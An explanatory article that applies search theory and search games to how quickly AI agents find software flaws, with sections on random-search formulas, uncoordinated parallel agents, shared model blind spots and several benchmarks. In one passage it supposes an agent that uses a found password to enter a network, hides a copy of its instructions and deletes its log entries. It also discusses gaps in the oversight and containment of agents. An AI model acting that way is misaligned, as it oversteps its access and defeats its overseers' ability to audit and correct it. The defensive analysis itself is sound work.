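# Search games and the speed at which AI agents find exploitable flaws

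## Basic concepts of search and inspection

Search theory is a branch of operations research, the mathematical study of how to plan and run operations. It is used to calculate how the chance of finding something hidden grows with search effort. A search game adds an opponent who hides the thing, moves it or inspects. AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little human guidance. Search theory and search games help answer how quickly these agents can find a weakness in the systems around them, and how the people responsible for those systems should search to find it first.

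A company's payment service might contain four weaknesses that nobody knows about. A criminal's AI agents try one odd input after another in the hope of hitting any of them, while the company's security team searches the same code with its own agents. If the team finds one weakness on a Monday and needs until Friday to write, test and install the fix, the criminal's agents may find it too during those four days, in which case finding it first won't have protected the service.

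A flaw is a weakness in a system that lets someone who finds it do what the system should prevent, such as a refund form that accepts a negative amount. A searcher is anyone looking for the hidden thing, so the criminal's agents and the security team are both searchers. Rediscovery happens when someone independently finds a flaw that someone else has already found. The repair delay is the four days from Monday to Friday. If the company notices the odd inputs, the response delay is the time it then needs to stop further attempts.

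Flaws also exist in the arrangements under which a company runs its own AI agents. Oversight means checks by people or other systems on what an agent does, such as an engineer reading a sample of its code changes. A reviewer who never opens very long files leaves a flaw in oversight. Containment means technical limits on what an agent can reach or change, such as a test machine without an internet connection. A forgotten open network port is a flaw in containment. Containment is close to ordinary software, but oversight is less so because a tired reviewer may miss something they would catch on another day, and an agent that got past the reviewer once may not get past again by the same route.

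### How to measure a search

*Search Theory* (Morse, 1974) describes a person looking for one book on a large, unordered bookcase. The eyes jump two to four times a second, and each glimpse has some small chance *g* of landing on the right book. After *n* glimpses, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − *g*)^*n*, which is very nearly 1 − e^(−*ng*) when *g* is small. Morse reports that people scan between 100 and 200 books a minute.

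The search rate is the chance per unit of time that a searcher finds a given flaw that is still unfound. At 150 books a minute in a case of 3,000, the rate for the one wanted book is 150/3,000, or 0.05 a minute. (Morse uses the same term for the 150.)

The detection function is the probability of finding a thing as a function of the effort spent searching where it lies. For a random search of the bookcase, it is 1 − e^(−0.05*t*) after *t* minutes. This gives a 63% chance of finding the book after 20 minutes and 86% after 40, so doubling the effort much less than doubles the chance. Someone who went along the shelves in order and never missed a title would be certain to find the book within 20 minutes. *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) defines the function separately for each place, so an hour spent on the wrong bookcase does not raise the chance of finding the book.

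The overlook probability is the chance that a searcher who looks in the right place still misses the flaw. A code scanner that catches a certain error three times in four has an overlook probability of one quarter for that error. A failed look therefore makes a place less likely to hold the flaw but does not rule it out. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) gives an example with two equally likely boxes, where a look into the correct box succeeds half the time. After one failed look, the chance that the target is in that box drops from 1/2 to 1/3, so the searcher should try the other box next. If that look also fails, the two boxes are equally likely again.

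These calculations treat each look as an independent trial. In *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, Koopman (1956) tied such methods to visual detection, where separate glimpses are essentially independent. Repeated software scans may not be, because a scanner that lacks the rule for detecting an error will miss it on every run.

### From submarines to search games

Search theory dates from the Second World War, when the US Navy wanted to make better use of its ships and aircraft against enemy submarines. A research group under Morse issued its first technical report, on the submarine search problem, in May 1942. *Search Theory* (2017), a magazine article from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, calls the mathematician Bernard Koopman the founder of the field, although he joined the group only in 1943, according to INFORMS's *Bernard O. Koopman*. Koopman consolidated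 the group's many studies, and added to them, in a then-classified report, *Search and Screening* (Koopman, 1946). *Search Games* (Hohzaki, 2016) treats that report as the start of the academic study of search. Three journal papers followed in 1956 and 1957, on the movements of searcher and target, on detection, and on the best distribution of effort.

Search theory has helped find things lost by accident. When the submarine USS Scorpion sank in 1968, analysts used several scenarios of the loss to map the probable locations of the wreck. According to INFORMS, searchers found it after about five months, within 200 yards of the map's most probable cell. The US Coast Guard uses the same methods to plan rescues at sea.

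Some targets react to the search. *Studies in Search for a Conscious Evader* (Norris, 1962) uses the example of a moonshiner in the hills of Tennessee. Each day a federal agent searches one area, and may overlook the still even when searching the right area. Each night the moonshiner, who can see where the agent has been, decides whether to move the still, which would reduce production. The moonshiner is a hider, a player who chooses where to place something so that it is hard to find. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss.

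*A 2-Player N-Region Search Game* (Bram, 1963) describes a game in which the hider picks one of *N* regions and stays there while the searcher looks into one region at a time. The hider's payoff is the expected number of looks. Bram proved that this box game has a solution, and it is usually named after Bram, although Norris had treated the case without moves four months earlier. Many accounts start with Rufus Isaacs's book *Differential Games* (1965), in which the hider chooses a point in a continuous region, the searcher chooses a path through it, and the payoff is the time to discovery. Isaacs also posed the problem of a princess and a monster who move about a dark circular arena, neither able to see the other until they are close. Shmuel Gal extended these games to networks in 1979, with hiders that stay put or move, and Gal and Steve Alpern collected the results in a book in 2003. Lidbetter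 traces this history.

Search games have far fewer recorded practical uses than the search for lost objects. In 1974 Morse thought the theory of conscious evaders was not yet ready for use in any real situation. Lawrence Stone, who had advised the Scorpion searchers at sea, co-wrote a 2016 book on moving targets in which only one chapter deals with targets that try to evade or cooperate. The INFORMS article on Stone mentions detecting intruders in computer networks as future work.

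### Mixed strategies and commitment

Search games add unpredictability to the older theory. Suppose a border has two stretches, one open and one forested, and a patrol can guard only one each night. The patrol stops 90% of the people who try to cross the open stretch when it is guarded, but only 30% of those who try to cross the guarded forest. If the patrol always guards the same stretch, everyone will cross at the other. Morse's rule is to guard each stretch with a probability inversely proportional to the chance of stopping someone there. The patrol therefore guards the open ground on a quarter of nights, chosen at random, and the forest on the rest. Anyone who crosses then has a 22.5% chance of being stopped, whichever stretch they choose.

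Such a plan is a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities so that an opponent cannot predict it. The infiltrators can also use a mixed strategy. If they cross on open ground a quarter of the time and in the forest otherwise, the patrol stops 22.5% of them whichever stretch it guards. That figure is the value of the game, the average result each side of a zero-sum game can guarantee by playing its best mixed strategy.

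People are bad at this kind of randomness. *Playing Hide-and-Seek* (Chapman, Tyson and colleagues, 2014) points out that attackers on computer networks tend to reuse the same intermediate machines and addresses, out of habit or because they have no others. A searcher who records past hiding places can then do better than the value of the game.

The patrol and the infiltrators choose without knowing what the other side has chosen. In a Stackelberg game, by contrast, one side, the leader, commits to a policy first, and the other sees it and responds. A company is the leader if it announces that it will review a random one in twenty of its agents' sessions, and keeps to it. It announces only the probability of review and keeps secret which sessions the reviewers will open. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes an inspector who becomes the leader by announcing a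 strategy and being bound by it.

### Three situations that look alike

A single incident can involve three different kinds of search. For example, an AI agent on a test machine might come across a forgotten password and use it to get into the company's network. It could then store a copy of its instructions in a folder where it expects nobody to look, and afterwards delete the log entries that recorded these actions.

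Nobody hid the password, and both the agent and the security team could have looked for it. Most software flaws are like this. They suit the older search theory because a programmer's mistake does not react to the search, and past mistakes give some indication of where others are. Morse listed finding faults in complex equipment as one use of the theory, and noted that several faults may be present at once. The agent and the security team compete to find a flaw first.

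The searcher's estimate of where the target is likely to be may be wrong. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) shows that if a plan maximises the chance of detection at every moment according to such an estimate, its true chance of success still approaches certainty as the search time grows without limit. This is of limited help to a defender racing to find a flaw, because a rival may find it long before then.

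With the stored copy, an opponent has chosen the hiding place. Past cases are useful only to the extent that the opponent is predictable, and a defender who always starts with the most likely folders teaches the opponent to avoid them. This is the situation in Bram's box game. Writers do not always distinguish it from the search for accidental flaws. Chapman and colleagues, for example, suggest that a network administrator can be the hider and the network's vulnerabilities the hidden objects. That fits only when the administrator knows which machines are weak and decides where to put them, and administrators are unaware of most flaws.

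The deleted log entries are an example of a third situation, in which the agent hides its own conduct and an inspector searches, possibly with nothing to find. Norris had arms-control inspection in mind but assumed that a clandestine operation existed, because the game was interesting only in that case. In the inspection game that Melvin Dresher proposed in 1962, the inspected party chooses whether to act legally. Hohzaki treats this line of work as separate from the one that descends from Koopman. When the inspected party has this choice, a search that finds nothing can be a success, because the prospect of inspection may have deterred a violation, which is the best result an inspector can have. It may also mean that the inspector overlooked a violation.

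Defenders search the wrong places when they misjudge whether a flaw is accidental or planted. A defender who treats every mistake as the work of a cunning opponent will spend time on places where programmers rarely go wrong. If the flaw is a planted back door and the defender assumes it is a mistake, they will look where mistakes usually occur, but an informed opponent will have put it somewhere else.

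### Speed, number and skill

In Morse's bookcase example, the search rate is the number of glimpses a minute times the chance that a glimpse succeeds. The search rate of AI agents similarly depends on their number (*k*), their speed in attempts an hour (*v*) and their skill, measured as the small chance that an attempt exposes a given flaw (*g*). If the attempts are independent, the combined search rate is about *k* × *v* × *g*. Ten agents that each make 60 attempts an hour, with a chance of one in 100,000 per attempt, have a combined rate of 0.006 an hour and take about 167 hours on average to find the flaw. Doubling their number, speed or skill reduces the average to about 83 hours.

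Outside the formula, the three factors have different effects. A faster agent makes the same attempts sooner, but only as far as the target allows. A login page that accepts one try a minute limits even a fast agent to that rate. The benefit of using more agents depends heavily on the assumption that their attempts are independent. Ten copies of one model with the same instructions may make many of the same attempts, and if they all make exactly the same attempts in the same order, ten do no better than one.

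Skill differs from flaw to flaw and may be zero for some. An agent that cannot follow the logic of an encryption protocol has no chance of finding a subtle error in it on any attempt, so using more such agents or running them faster does not help. A more capable model may raise *g* above zero, making it possible to find flaws that no earlier agent could. Skill also reduces wasted effort. The person at the bookcase keeps stopping to check titles that turn out to be wrong, and Morse counts these false alarms as a reduction in the search rate.

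Defenders can use the same three means. Neither side can tell from the number of flaws found in a month which of the three has changed. Suppose a company's agents find twice as many flaws as they did the month before. If they did so because they ran twice as fast, the company has found sooner what its old agents would have found anyway. If they did so because they are more skilled, some of the new flaws may be of a kind that the old agents could never have found, however long they ran, and the company has reason to search again in code that it had considered free of flaws.

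## How search speed changes the chance of finding a flaw

Suppose a company's code contains one flaw, and a criminal's AI agents become ten times faster without becoming more skilled. Their chance of finding the flaw within a week rises less than tenfold, and sometimes much less. Koopman's formula for random search, which dates from the hunt for submarines, gives the size of the increase. The review *SoK* (2026) reports that AI agents now find, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human intervention, so the searcher in the formula can be an agent.

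### The random-search formula

The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives the formula for a stationary object that is equally likely to be anywhere in a stretch of sea of area *A*. An observer follows a path of length *L* and sees everything within a strip of width *W* along it, and nothing outside. The path is random in that its different parts are placed independently of one another.

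Cut the path into *n* short pieces. Each piece sweeps an area of *WL*/*n*, so it misses the object with probability 1 − *WL*/(*nA*). Because the pieces are independent, the chance that all of them miss is this number multiplied by itself *n* times, which approaches e^(−*WL*/*A*) as *n* grows. The chance of finding the object is therefore

*P* = 1 − e^(−*WL*/*A*).

The ratio *WL*/*A* is called the coverage. At a coverage of 1, the observer has swept an area as large as the whole region, but *P* is only 63% because a random path crosses some places repeatedly and misses others.

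For a flaw, the sea becomes the set of things an agent could try, and the path becomes its attempts. A searcher that moves at speed *v* for a time *T* covers a length *vT*, so the coverage is (*Wv*/*A*) × *T*. The quantity *Wv*/*A* is the search rate, λ. If the searcher becomes *s* times faster, the rate becomes *s*λ and the formula becomes

*P* = 1 − e^(−*s*λ*T*).

The multiplier *s* applies only to the search itself. Other steps, such as confirming a suspected flaw, may not speed up at all.

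If a flaw has a search rate of 0.05 a week and the search lasts one week, then λ*T* = 0.05 and the chance of finding the flaw at base speed is 4.9%. At ten times the speed, the chance is 39%, about eight times the chance at base speed. At a hundred times the speed, it is 99%, about twenty times the chance at base speed.

The product *s*λ*T* is the average number of times the search would hit the flaw if it continued after the first hit, and *P* is the chance of at least one hit. At base speed the average is 0.05, and second hits are so rare that doubling the speed almost doubles *P*, from 4.9% to 9.5%. At a hundred times base speed the average is five, but hits after the first don't increase *P*, so doubling the speed again adds less than one percentage point to it.

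The chance levels off only for a fixed deadline. The average time to find the flaw keeps falling in inverse proportion to speed, from 20 weeks to two weeks to 1.4 days. The chance depends only on speed multiplied by time, so a defender can offset faster search by removing the flaw sooner. To hold the criminal's chance at 4.9% against agents ten times faster, the company would have to remove the flaw within 17 hours instead of a week.

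An orderly search, such as going along the bookcase shelf by shelf, has a better chance of finding the flaw than the formula gives. Its chance would be 5% at base speed, 50% at ten times that speed and 100% at twenty times. Koopman thought real searches fall between random and orderly, and the Coast Guard treats random search as a lower bound for an organised one. AI agents that keep notes on what they have tried should also fall between the two.

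The lower bound fails if the searcher is systematically wrong about where to look. The Coast Guard gives the example of a search pattern designed for a stationary target when the survivors are drifting. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in software. One AI agent spent more than 275 turns sending variations of one kind of request to the login-management program ZITADEL, which offered the relevant operation through a different kind of interface. Running this agent faster would only have produced more useless requests. A second agent found the right interface by reading the code that ZITADEL sends to its users, although it also failed to complete the attack.

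### Several flaws, any one of which will do

An attacker usually needs only one way in. If a system has several flaws and the search for each is independent of the others, the chance of missing all of them is the product of the separate chances of missing. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the rates add:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*s*(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₘ)*T*).

If the criminal finds each of the payment service's four unknown flaws at a rate of 0.05 a week, the total rate is 0.2 a week. The chance of finding at least one within a week is then 18% at base speed and 86% at ten times that speed. With several flaws to find, the attacker therefore reaches the flat part of the curve sooner.

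The total rate matters more than the number of flaws. Suppose one of the four flaws has a rate of 0.17 and the others 0.01 each. The total is still 0.2, so the attacker's overall chance is unchanged. But repairing the easiest flaw to find reduces the weekly chance at base speed from 18% to 3%, whereas repairing one of four equal flaws reduces it only to 14%.

The sum applies only when the same attempts can find any of the flaws. If an agent has to work on the login page and the refund form separately, time spent on one is not available for the other, so the rates have to reflect how the agent divides its time.

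### When there may be nothing to find

So far a flaw was certain to exist. If it exists only with probability π, the chance of finding it is

*P* = π(1 − e^(−*s*λ*T*)).

*P* cannot exceed π, however large *s* becomes. With π = 0.3 and λ*T* = 0.05, *P* is 1.5% at base speed, 12% at ten times that speed and just under 30% at a hundred times, so a further thousandfold increase would add almost nothing.

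How far π is below one depends on the question. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the supply of undiscovered flaws in deployed software is practically unlimited. The argument starts from Turing's proof that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and from Rice's theorem, which extends this to every non-trivial property of what a program does. Therefore, no general procedure can list all the flaws in every program. This does not prove that a given program has another flaw, and engineers can prove specific properties of specific programs. But for a large system that keeps changing, it is reasonable to set π close to one if any flaw counts.

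Even if a system had infinitely many flaws, an attacker could take a long time to find one. If the first flaw had a rate of 0.025 a week and each later flaw had half the rate of the one before, the rates would add up to 0.05. The attacker's chance of finding a flaw in a given week would be 4.9%, the same as with a single flaw that had a rate of 0.05.

π can be well below one for narrower questions, such as whether a company's test machine has any route to the internet that this year's agents could discover. An agent that lacks the skill to find a flaw gets the same results as it would if there were no flaw, so it is more useful to define π as the chance that there is a flaw the agent could find.

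A search that finds nothing lowers that chance. Suppose a company has 1,000 test machines and 300 of them have an open route, so π = 0.3. It searches each one long enough that λ*T* = 2. The search finds the route in about 259 of the 300 and misses it in 41. It also finds nothing in the other 700, which have no route. Of the 741 machines where the search came up empty, 41 have an open route, or about 5.5%. In general, the chance that a flaw exists after a fruitless search is

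π e^(−*s*λ*T*) / (1 − π + π e^(−*s*λ*T*)).

Speed helps the defender here. At a rate of 0.05 a week, reaching λ*T* = 2 takes 40 weeks at base speed but one week with agents forty times faster. Both searches give the company the same reassurance, provided it is right about the rate.

### When the difficulty is uncertain

The rate at which an agent finds flaws is usually unknown. Search theorists had the same problem with sonar and lookouts, whose performance depends on conditions nobody can measure in advance. Richardson and Belkin (1972), in *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width*, modeled the unknown detection capability with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. Its density at rate λ is proportional to λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ), and its average is α/β. When α is small, most rates are close to zero and a few are much larger than the average.

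To get the chance of finding the flaw, average the chance of failure, e^(−*s*λ*T*), over all possible rates. Multiplying the density by this term simply replaces β with β + *sT*, and the average comes out as (β/(β + *sT*))^α. The chance of success is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 + *sT*/β)^(−α).

With α = 0.2, β = 4 and *T* = 1 week, the average rate is 0.2/4 = 0.05, as before. The results are very different at high speed:

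| Speed | Known rate of 0.05 | Same rate, but the flaw exists with probability 0.3 | Gamma-distributed rate with average 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 4.9% | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| 10× | 39% | 12% | 22% |
| 100× | 99% | 30% | 48% |
| 1,000× | 100% | 30% | 67% |

To have a 90% chance of success, the searcher needs to be 46 times faster if the rate is known and about 400,000 times faster if it follows the gamma distribution.

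Extra speed helps less when the flaw's rate is uncertain, because a few easy flaws account for most of the average rate. In this distribution, only about a quarter of flaws have a rate above 0.05, and half have a rate below about 0.005. A tenfold increase in speed adds little for the easiest flaws, which the searcher would probably have found anyway. Nearly a third have rates below 0.0005, and for these even a hundredfold increase gives a chance of less than 5%. Any spread of rates has this effect, because the chance of success follows an exponential curve that flattens as the rate rises. Spreading the rates out around the same average therefore always lowers the overall chance of success.

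If an attacker needs only one of several flaws, the chance of success depends on whether the flaws' difficulties vary independently. Suppose each of four flaws has its own rate, drawn independently from this distribution. At least one is then likely to be fairly easy to find, and the attacker's chance is 16% at base speed, 63% at ten times that speed and 93% at a hundred times. If all four share one unknown rate, for example because nobody knows how skilled the agents are, the chances are 13%, 38% and 60%. Even if most flaws are hard to find, a defender therefore has little protection when the system has many of them.

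### Fruitless searches with an unknown rate

When the rate is unknown, finding nothing may mean that there is no flaw or that the flaw is harder to find than the searcher thought. Tatsuno and Kisi (1982), in *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability*, accounted for both possibilities and proved that the chance of success per unit of time never rises while a search finds nothing. Their proof assumes random search, so an agent that gradually learns how a system works could be an exception.

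The second explanation makes a failed search much less reassuring. The company in the earlier example started with π = 0.3, searched forty times as hard as its base effort, and found nothing. With a known rate of 0.05, the remaining chance of a flaw was 5.5%. If the rate instead follows the gamma distribution above, (1 + 40/4)^(−0.2) replaces the exponential term in the update, and the remaining chance is 21%. If the company had merely assumed the average rate, it would be wrong to treat the system as nearly safe.

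One way to learn the rate is to plant dummies for the searcher to find. Tatsuno and Kisi studied a search in which dummies that look like the real object to the sensor are scattered over the area, and the searcher uses the number of hits on them to help decide when to stop. In one of their examples, the object exists with probability one half, and the search must have an overall 49.9% chance of finding it, close to the maximum of 50%. Counting dummies cut the average search time from 13.3 units to 4.3. For a target of 44%, it cut the time by only about 5%.

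A security team could similarly plant flaws in a copy of its code and count how many its agents find. The count would be useful only if the planted flaws were about as hard to find as the natural ones, and the team will struggle to match that difficulty if it doesn't know which natural flaws it has missed.

### Why an average rate gives poor forecasts

Tests of AI agents show that flaws differ greatly in difficulty. Yang and colleagues gave six agent systems 132 real flaws in the business rules of applications, such as a check that lets an ordinary user create an access token for an administrator. Each system made two attempts at each flaw, one with access to the source code, and had 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. The systems succeeded in 14.6% of attempts. All twelve attempts failed on 69 of the flaws, compared with about 19 expected from the systems' success rates if each system had been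 equally likely to succeed against every flaw.

Yang and colleagues then chose ten of those 69 flaws, added two newer models, and allowed 60 minutes and $50 per attempt. If an hour-long attempt worked like three separate 20-minute attempts, each with the average 14.6% chance of success, it would succeed about 38% of the time. Of the 139 attempts that the model providers' safeguards did not block, eight succeeded, or 6%, and five of those finished within the old limits. Seven of the ten flaws remained unfound. The 38% estimate may be too high, because an hour-long attempt can stay stuck on one wrong idea when three fresh attempts might not. On the automation program n8n, one agent tried 10,000 identification numbers and many standard attacks without ever testing the rule that was broken. Still, the low success rate is roughly what one would expect, since twelve failed attempts had already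 filtered out the easier flaws.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the mathematics of such mixtures. They used records of language models making repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. For each problem, the chance of failing every attempt fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this chance across all problems fell much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. They proved that this happens when the density of single-attempt success rates follows a power law for success rates near zero, so there are enough very hard problems to dominate the average once the easy ones are solved.

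The gamma distribution has this shape. With α = 0.2, each further tenfold increase in speed eventually removes only about 37% of the remaining failures. Suppose a company measures a 4.4% chance of finding a flaw in a week and assumes that all flaws are alike. It would predict a 99% chance at a hundred times the speed, but the true chance is 48%. The company could not detect this error from its measurement at base speed, because the predicted and true curves almost coincide at low speed.

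Forecasts are more accurate when they start from the success rate on each flaw separately. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the distribution of those rates and used it to calculate the effect of more attempts. On artificial data, where they knew the right answer, their estimate of the power-law exponent had about a tenth of the error they got by extending the average success rate. The method is weakest for flaws that no attempt has found, because after 100 failures a flaw with a success rate of one in 10,000 looks the same as one the agent can never find. A fast enough agent will find the first kind, but flaws of the second kind set a ceiling, like π, that more speed can't raise.

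A new model can also change the rates themselves. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 71 hacking exercises, allowing up to 50 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) on each. Newer models solved harder exercises, solved them more reliably and needed fewer tokens for the ones they could solve. In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, the oldest model tested stopped making progress before it had used its 100 million tokens, apparently because it could not do the remaining steps. A newer model got much further. A forecast of what the old model would do at ten times the speed would have been little help in predicting the new one's performance, so a defender has to measure the rates again whenever the agents become more capable.

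## What many parallel agents add

A criminal who can't make an agent a hundred times faster can run a hundred agents instead. If the agents search randomly and independently, their search rates add up, so the effect is the same. Dividing the work among them makes the search faster still, but the gain is much smaller if they all miss the same flaws.

### Dividing the work

Suppose one of 10,100 files contains a flaw, and an agent that opens the right file always sees the flaw. A single agent needs 10,100 steps to reach the last file. A hundred agents can divide the files evenly, so that the first agent opens files 1, 101, 201 and so on, and the second opens files 2, 102, 202 and so on. They reach the last file after 101 steps, a hundred times sooner. In general, *k* searchers who divide the places evenly between them finish *k* times faster.

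This method breaks easily. Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh (2015), in *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination*, point out that if one searcher crashes, the team may never find the target, because nobody else checks that searcher's share. The searchers also need identical lists. If two searchers split a list into odd and even positions, and the second searcher's copy has an extra entry, every later item in that copy moves down by one. From there on, both searchers open the same items and neither opens the rest. This could happen if a programmer adds a file during the search.

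### Searching without coordination

Fraigniaud and colleagues worked out how fast *k* searchers can be if they never communicate. All of them follow the same instructions and differ only in their random choices. The boxes are in order of importance, and an opponent chooses which one holds the target. A lone searcher going down the list reaches box *x* after *x* steps, and the speed-up is *x* divided by the team's average time. For boxes far down the list, the best speed-up the team can guarantee is

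(*k*/4)(1 + 1/*k*)²,

which is about 25.5 for 100 searchers.

Each searcher opens two random boxes from the first *k* + 1, then two from the first 2(*k* + 1), then two from the first 3(*k* + 1), and so on, never choosing a box it has already opened. With 100 agents (*k* = 100), the range grows by 101 files every two steps, so file 10,100 comes into range at about step 200. Because the agents choose at random, it takes almost 200 more steps on average for one of them to open it. The total is about 396 steps, nearly four times the 101 steps a team would need if it had divided the list.

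The general formula follows from the chance *N* that one searcher has not yet opened box *x*. The chance that none of the *k* searchers has opened it is *N*^*k*, and summing this over all steps gives the average search time. The searchers can first open the box at step *t*₀ = 2*x*/(*k* + 1), and from then on *N*^*k* falls roughly as (*t*₀/*t*)^(2*k*/(*k*−1)). The sum is about *t*₀ × 2*k*/(*k* + 1), or 4*kx*/(*k* + 1)². Dividing *x* by this sum gives the speed-up.

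The loss comes from overlap. If the range grew faster, the agents would reach distant files sooner but leave more of the nearer ones unopened, and if it grew more slowly, they would open more files that others had already checked. But a larger team doesn't waste a much larger share of its looks. As in Koopman's random search, making as many looks as there are files covers roughly 63% of them, whether the team has ten members or a thousand. Overlap therefore slows the search by a factor that approaches four as the team grows.

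The factor is smaller when no opponent chooses the place. *Parallel Linear Search with no Coordination for a Randomly Placed Treasure* (Korman and Rodeh, 2018) considers a target that is equally likely to be in any of *M* boxes. At step *i*, each of *k* searchers opens a random box that it has not yet opened from the first *ik*. Once that range covers the whole list, each searcher picks from all the boxes it has not yet opened. The speed-up is *k*(*k* + 1)/(3*k* − 1), or about 34 for 100 searchers.

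This result still measures each search time relative to the box's position in the list, so a delay of ten steps counts for more at box 20 than at box 2,000. This weighting makes sense if the flaws near the top are the most urgent. If only the average time matters, the searchers can do better by choosing from the whole list from the start. A second paper, *Parallel Search with no Coordination* (Korman and Rodeh, 2018), gives an average time of about *M*/(*k* + 1) for this method, compared with *M*/(2*k*) for a team that divides the boxes. One searcher checking the boxes in order needs about *M*/2, so *k* searchers using this method are about (*k* + 1)/2 times as fast.

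| Agents | Work divided | No coordination, worst place | No coordination, random place, time relative to position | No coordination, random place, average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 25.5 | 33.8 | 50.5 |

All these figures compare the team with a single agent that never repeats itself. An agent that forgets where it has looked needs *M* steps on average, and *k* such agents need about *M*/*k*, so they get the full *k*-fold speed-up. Forgetting hardly matters in a large team, because each agent has little chance to repeat itself. With 100 agents, each has usually opened only about 1% of the boxes when one finds the target.

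Some places are usually more likely than others to contain a flaw. Korman and Rodeh show that uncoordinated searchers who know only how the places rank in likelihood take on average at most four times as long as a divided team, plus ten steps. Uncoordinated searchers cope better with breakdowns. If ten of the 100 crash at the start, the guaranteed speed-up falls only from 25.5 to 23, whereas a divided team has to notice the crashes and reassign the work.

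### Shared blind spots

So far, any agent that opened the right file saw the flaw. Real agents may read a function without seeing the flaw that another model finds there, and if they are copies of one model, they may all miss it. Let β be the chance that a flaw is one that all copies miss, however often they run. If they can see it, each run finds it with probability *r*, independently of the other runs. The chance that at least one of *k* runs finds the flaw is then

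*P* = (1 − β)(1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*).

With β = 0.4 and *r* = 0.05, a single run succeeds 3% of the time. The table compares copies of this model with fully independent searchers that have the same success rate.

| Runs | Copies with a shared blind spot | Independent searchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 24% | 26% |
| 100 | 60% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 100% |

The difference would be barely noticeable after ten runs, but by a hundred the copies' chance of finding the flaw has stopped rising. The formula has the same form as the one for a flaw that may not exist, but here the flaw does exist, and an attacker with another model may find it.

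A fruitless search by many copies is therefore less reassuring than it looks. In the example of the company with 1,000 test machines, 300 have an open route to the internet. If 100 independent searchers examined every machine and reported the routes they found, about 2% of the machines with no reported route would still have one. With 100 copies that share the blind spot, 15% would.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a scanner, BugStone-E2E, with a visible blind spot. The scanner picks out code that matches patterns from past flaws, discards matches that look harmless, and passes the rest to a language model to judge. The researchers ran it ten times on an old version of the image library Pillow, which contained 21 flaws that later became public. Only five of those flaws ever reached the model. A typical run reported one, and the ten runs together reported four.

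With β = 16/21 and *r* about 1/5, the formula predicts 4.5 flaws after ten runs. Independent runs with the same single-run success rate would have found about eight. The numbers are small, but they fit a shared blind spot much better than they fit independent runs.

The software around the model caused all 16 misses. It never selected the code for 14 of the flaws, and its filter discarded the other two, so changing the model would not have helped. Ten runs of the original model had already reported 97–99% of what each of three stronger models reported when given the same selected code. Using different scanners was more useful. On the encryption library wolfSSL, BugStone-E2E with two different models found 35 of 64 known flaws, and three other systems found eight more.

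### How much different models help

A second model helps to the extent that its blind spot differs from the first model's. Suppose a defender replaces 50 of the 100 copies with copies of another model that also has β = 0.4 and *r* = 0.05. If the two blind spots are independent, the chance of finding the flaw rises from 60% to 80%. If both models are blind to the same 30% of flaws, and each is also blind to a different 10%, the chance rises only to 68%.

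Models seem to share many errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated unknown quantities. On most question sets, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for answers from different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. A team of different models may therefore gain less from its variety as models improve.

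Combining different models gave a modest gain in a test on software. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, ran ten inexpensive models four times each on 95 real flaws, and gave them the files that contained the flaws. Four runs of the best model found 65 flaws, while one run of each of the four leading models together found an average of 68. All ten models together found 84 when they also had a generated summary of the code, and no run found the other 11. The researchers work for AISLE, which sells AI-based flaw detection. Its systems had originally found all 95 flaws, so the test contains none that those systems missed.

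Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of models and agent software twice each on one production program. The combinations found 265 confirmed flaws in total. The best combination found 60.4% of these in its two runs, and 14.3% were found by only one model. A defender who relied on the best combination would have missed about 105 flaws that other searchers could find.

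Comparing the members of a mixed team two at a time can give a misleading picture of how many flaws the whole team misses. Imagine three agents that each miss half of all flaws. In one team, either zero or two agents miss each flaw, so at least one agent finds every flaw. In another team, either one or three agents miss each flaw, and all three miss the same quarter of the flaws. In both teams, any two agents miss a quarter of the flaws in common, just as two independent agents would.

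Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and measures joint failure directly. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the rate that Chen predicted from their pairwise correlations. A defender should therefore test the whole team on known flaws and count the flaws that no agent finds. That count will still be too low if all the known flaws came from similar tools.

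### Snyk's repeated scans

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether a model reports the same flaws when it scans the same code again. Six scanners each examined ten small JavaScript projects five times, for a total of 300 scans. Five of the scanners were Claude models from Anthropic at various effort settings. The sixth was Snyk Code, a conventional analysis program that gives the same output every time, and its 44 findings served as the reference set.

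When a Claude model reported a finding in the reference set, it usually did so in all five runs. This was true of 134 of 158 such findings, counted separately for each of the five Claude configurations. The models also reported 161 findings outside the reference set, of which 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five.

The reference set came from Snyk Code, a tool that Snyk sells, so a model that disagreed with it wasn't necessarily wrong. In one project, every Claude run reported a flaw that would let an attacker insert database commands, and Tal and colleagues think Snyk Code had probably missed a real flaw. In another, every run reported the same kind of flaw, but the report was false because the function only printed the command and returned an empty list.

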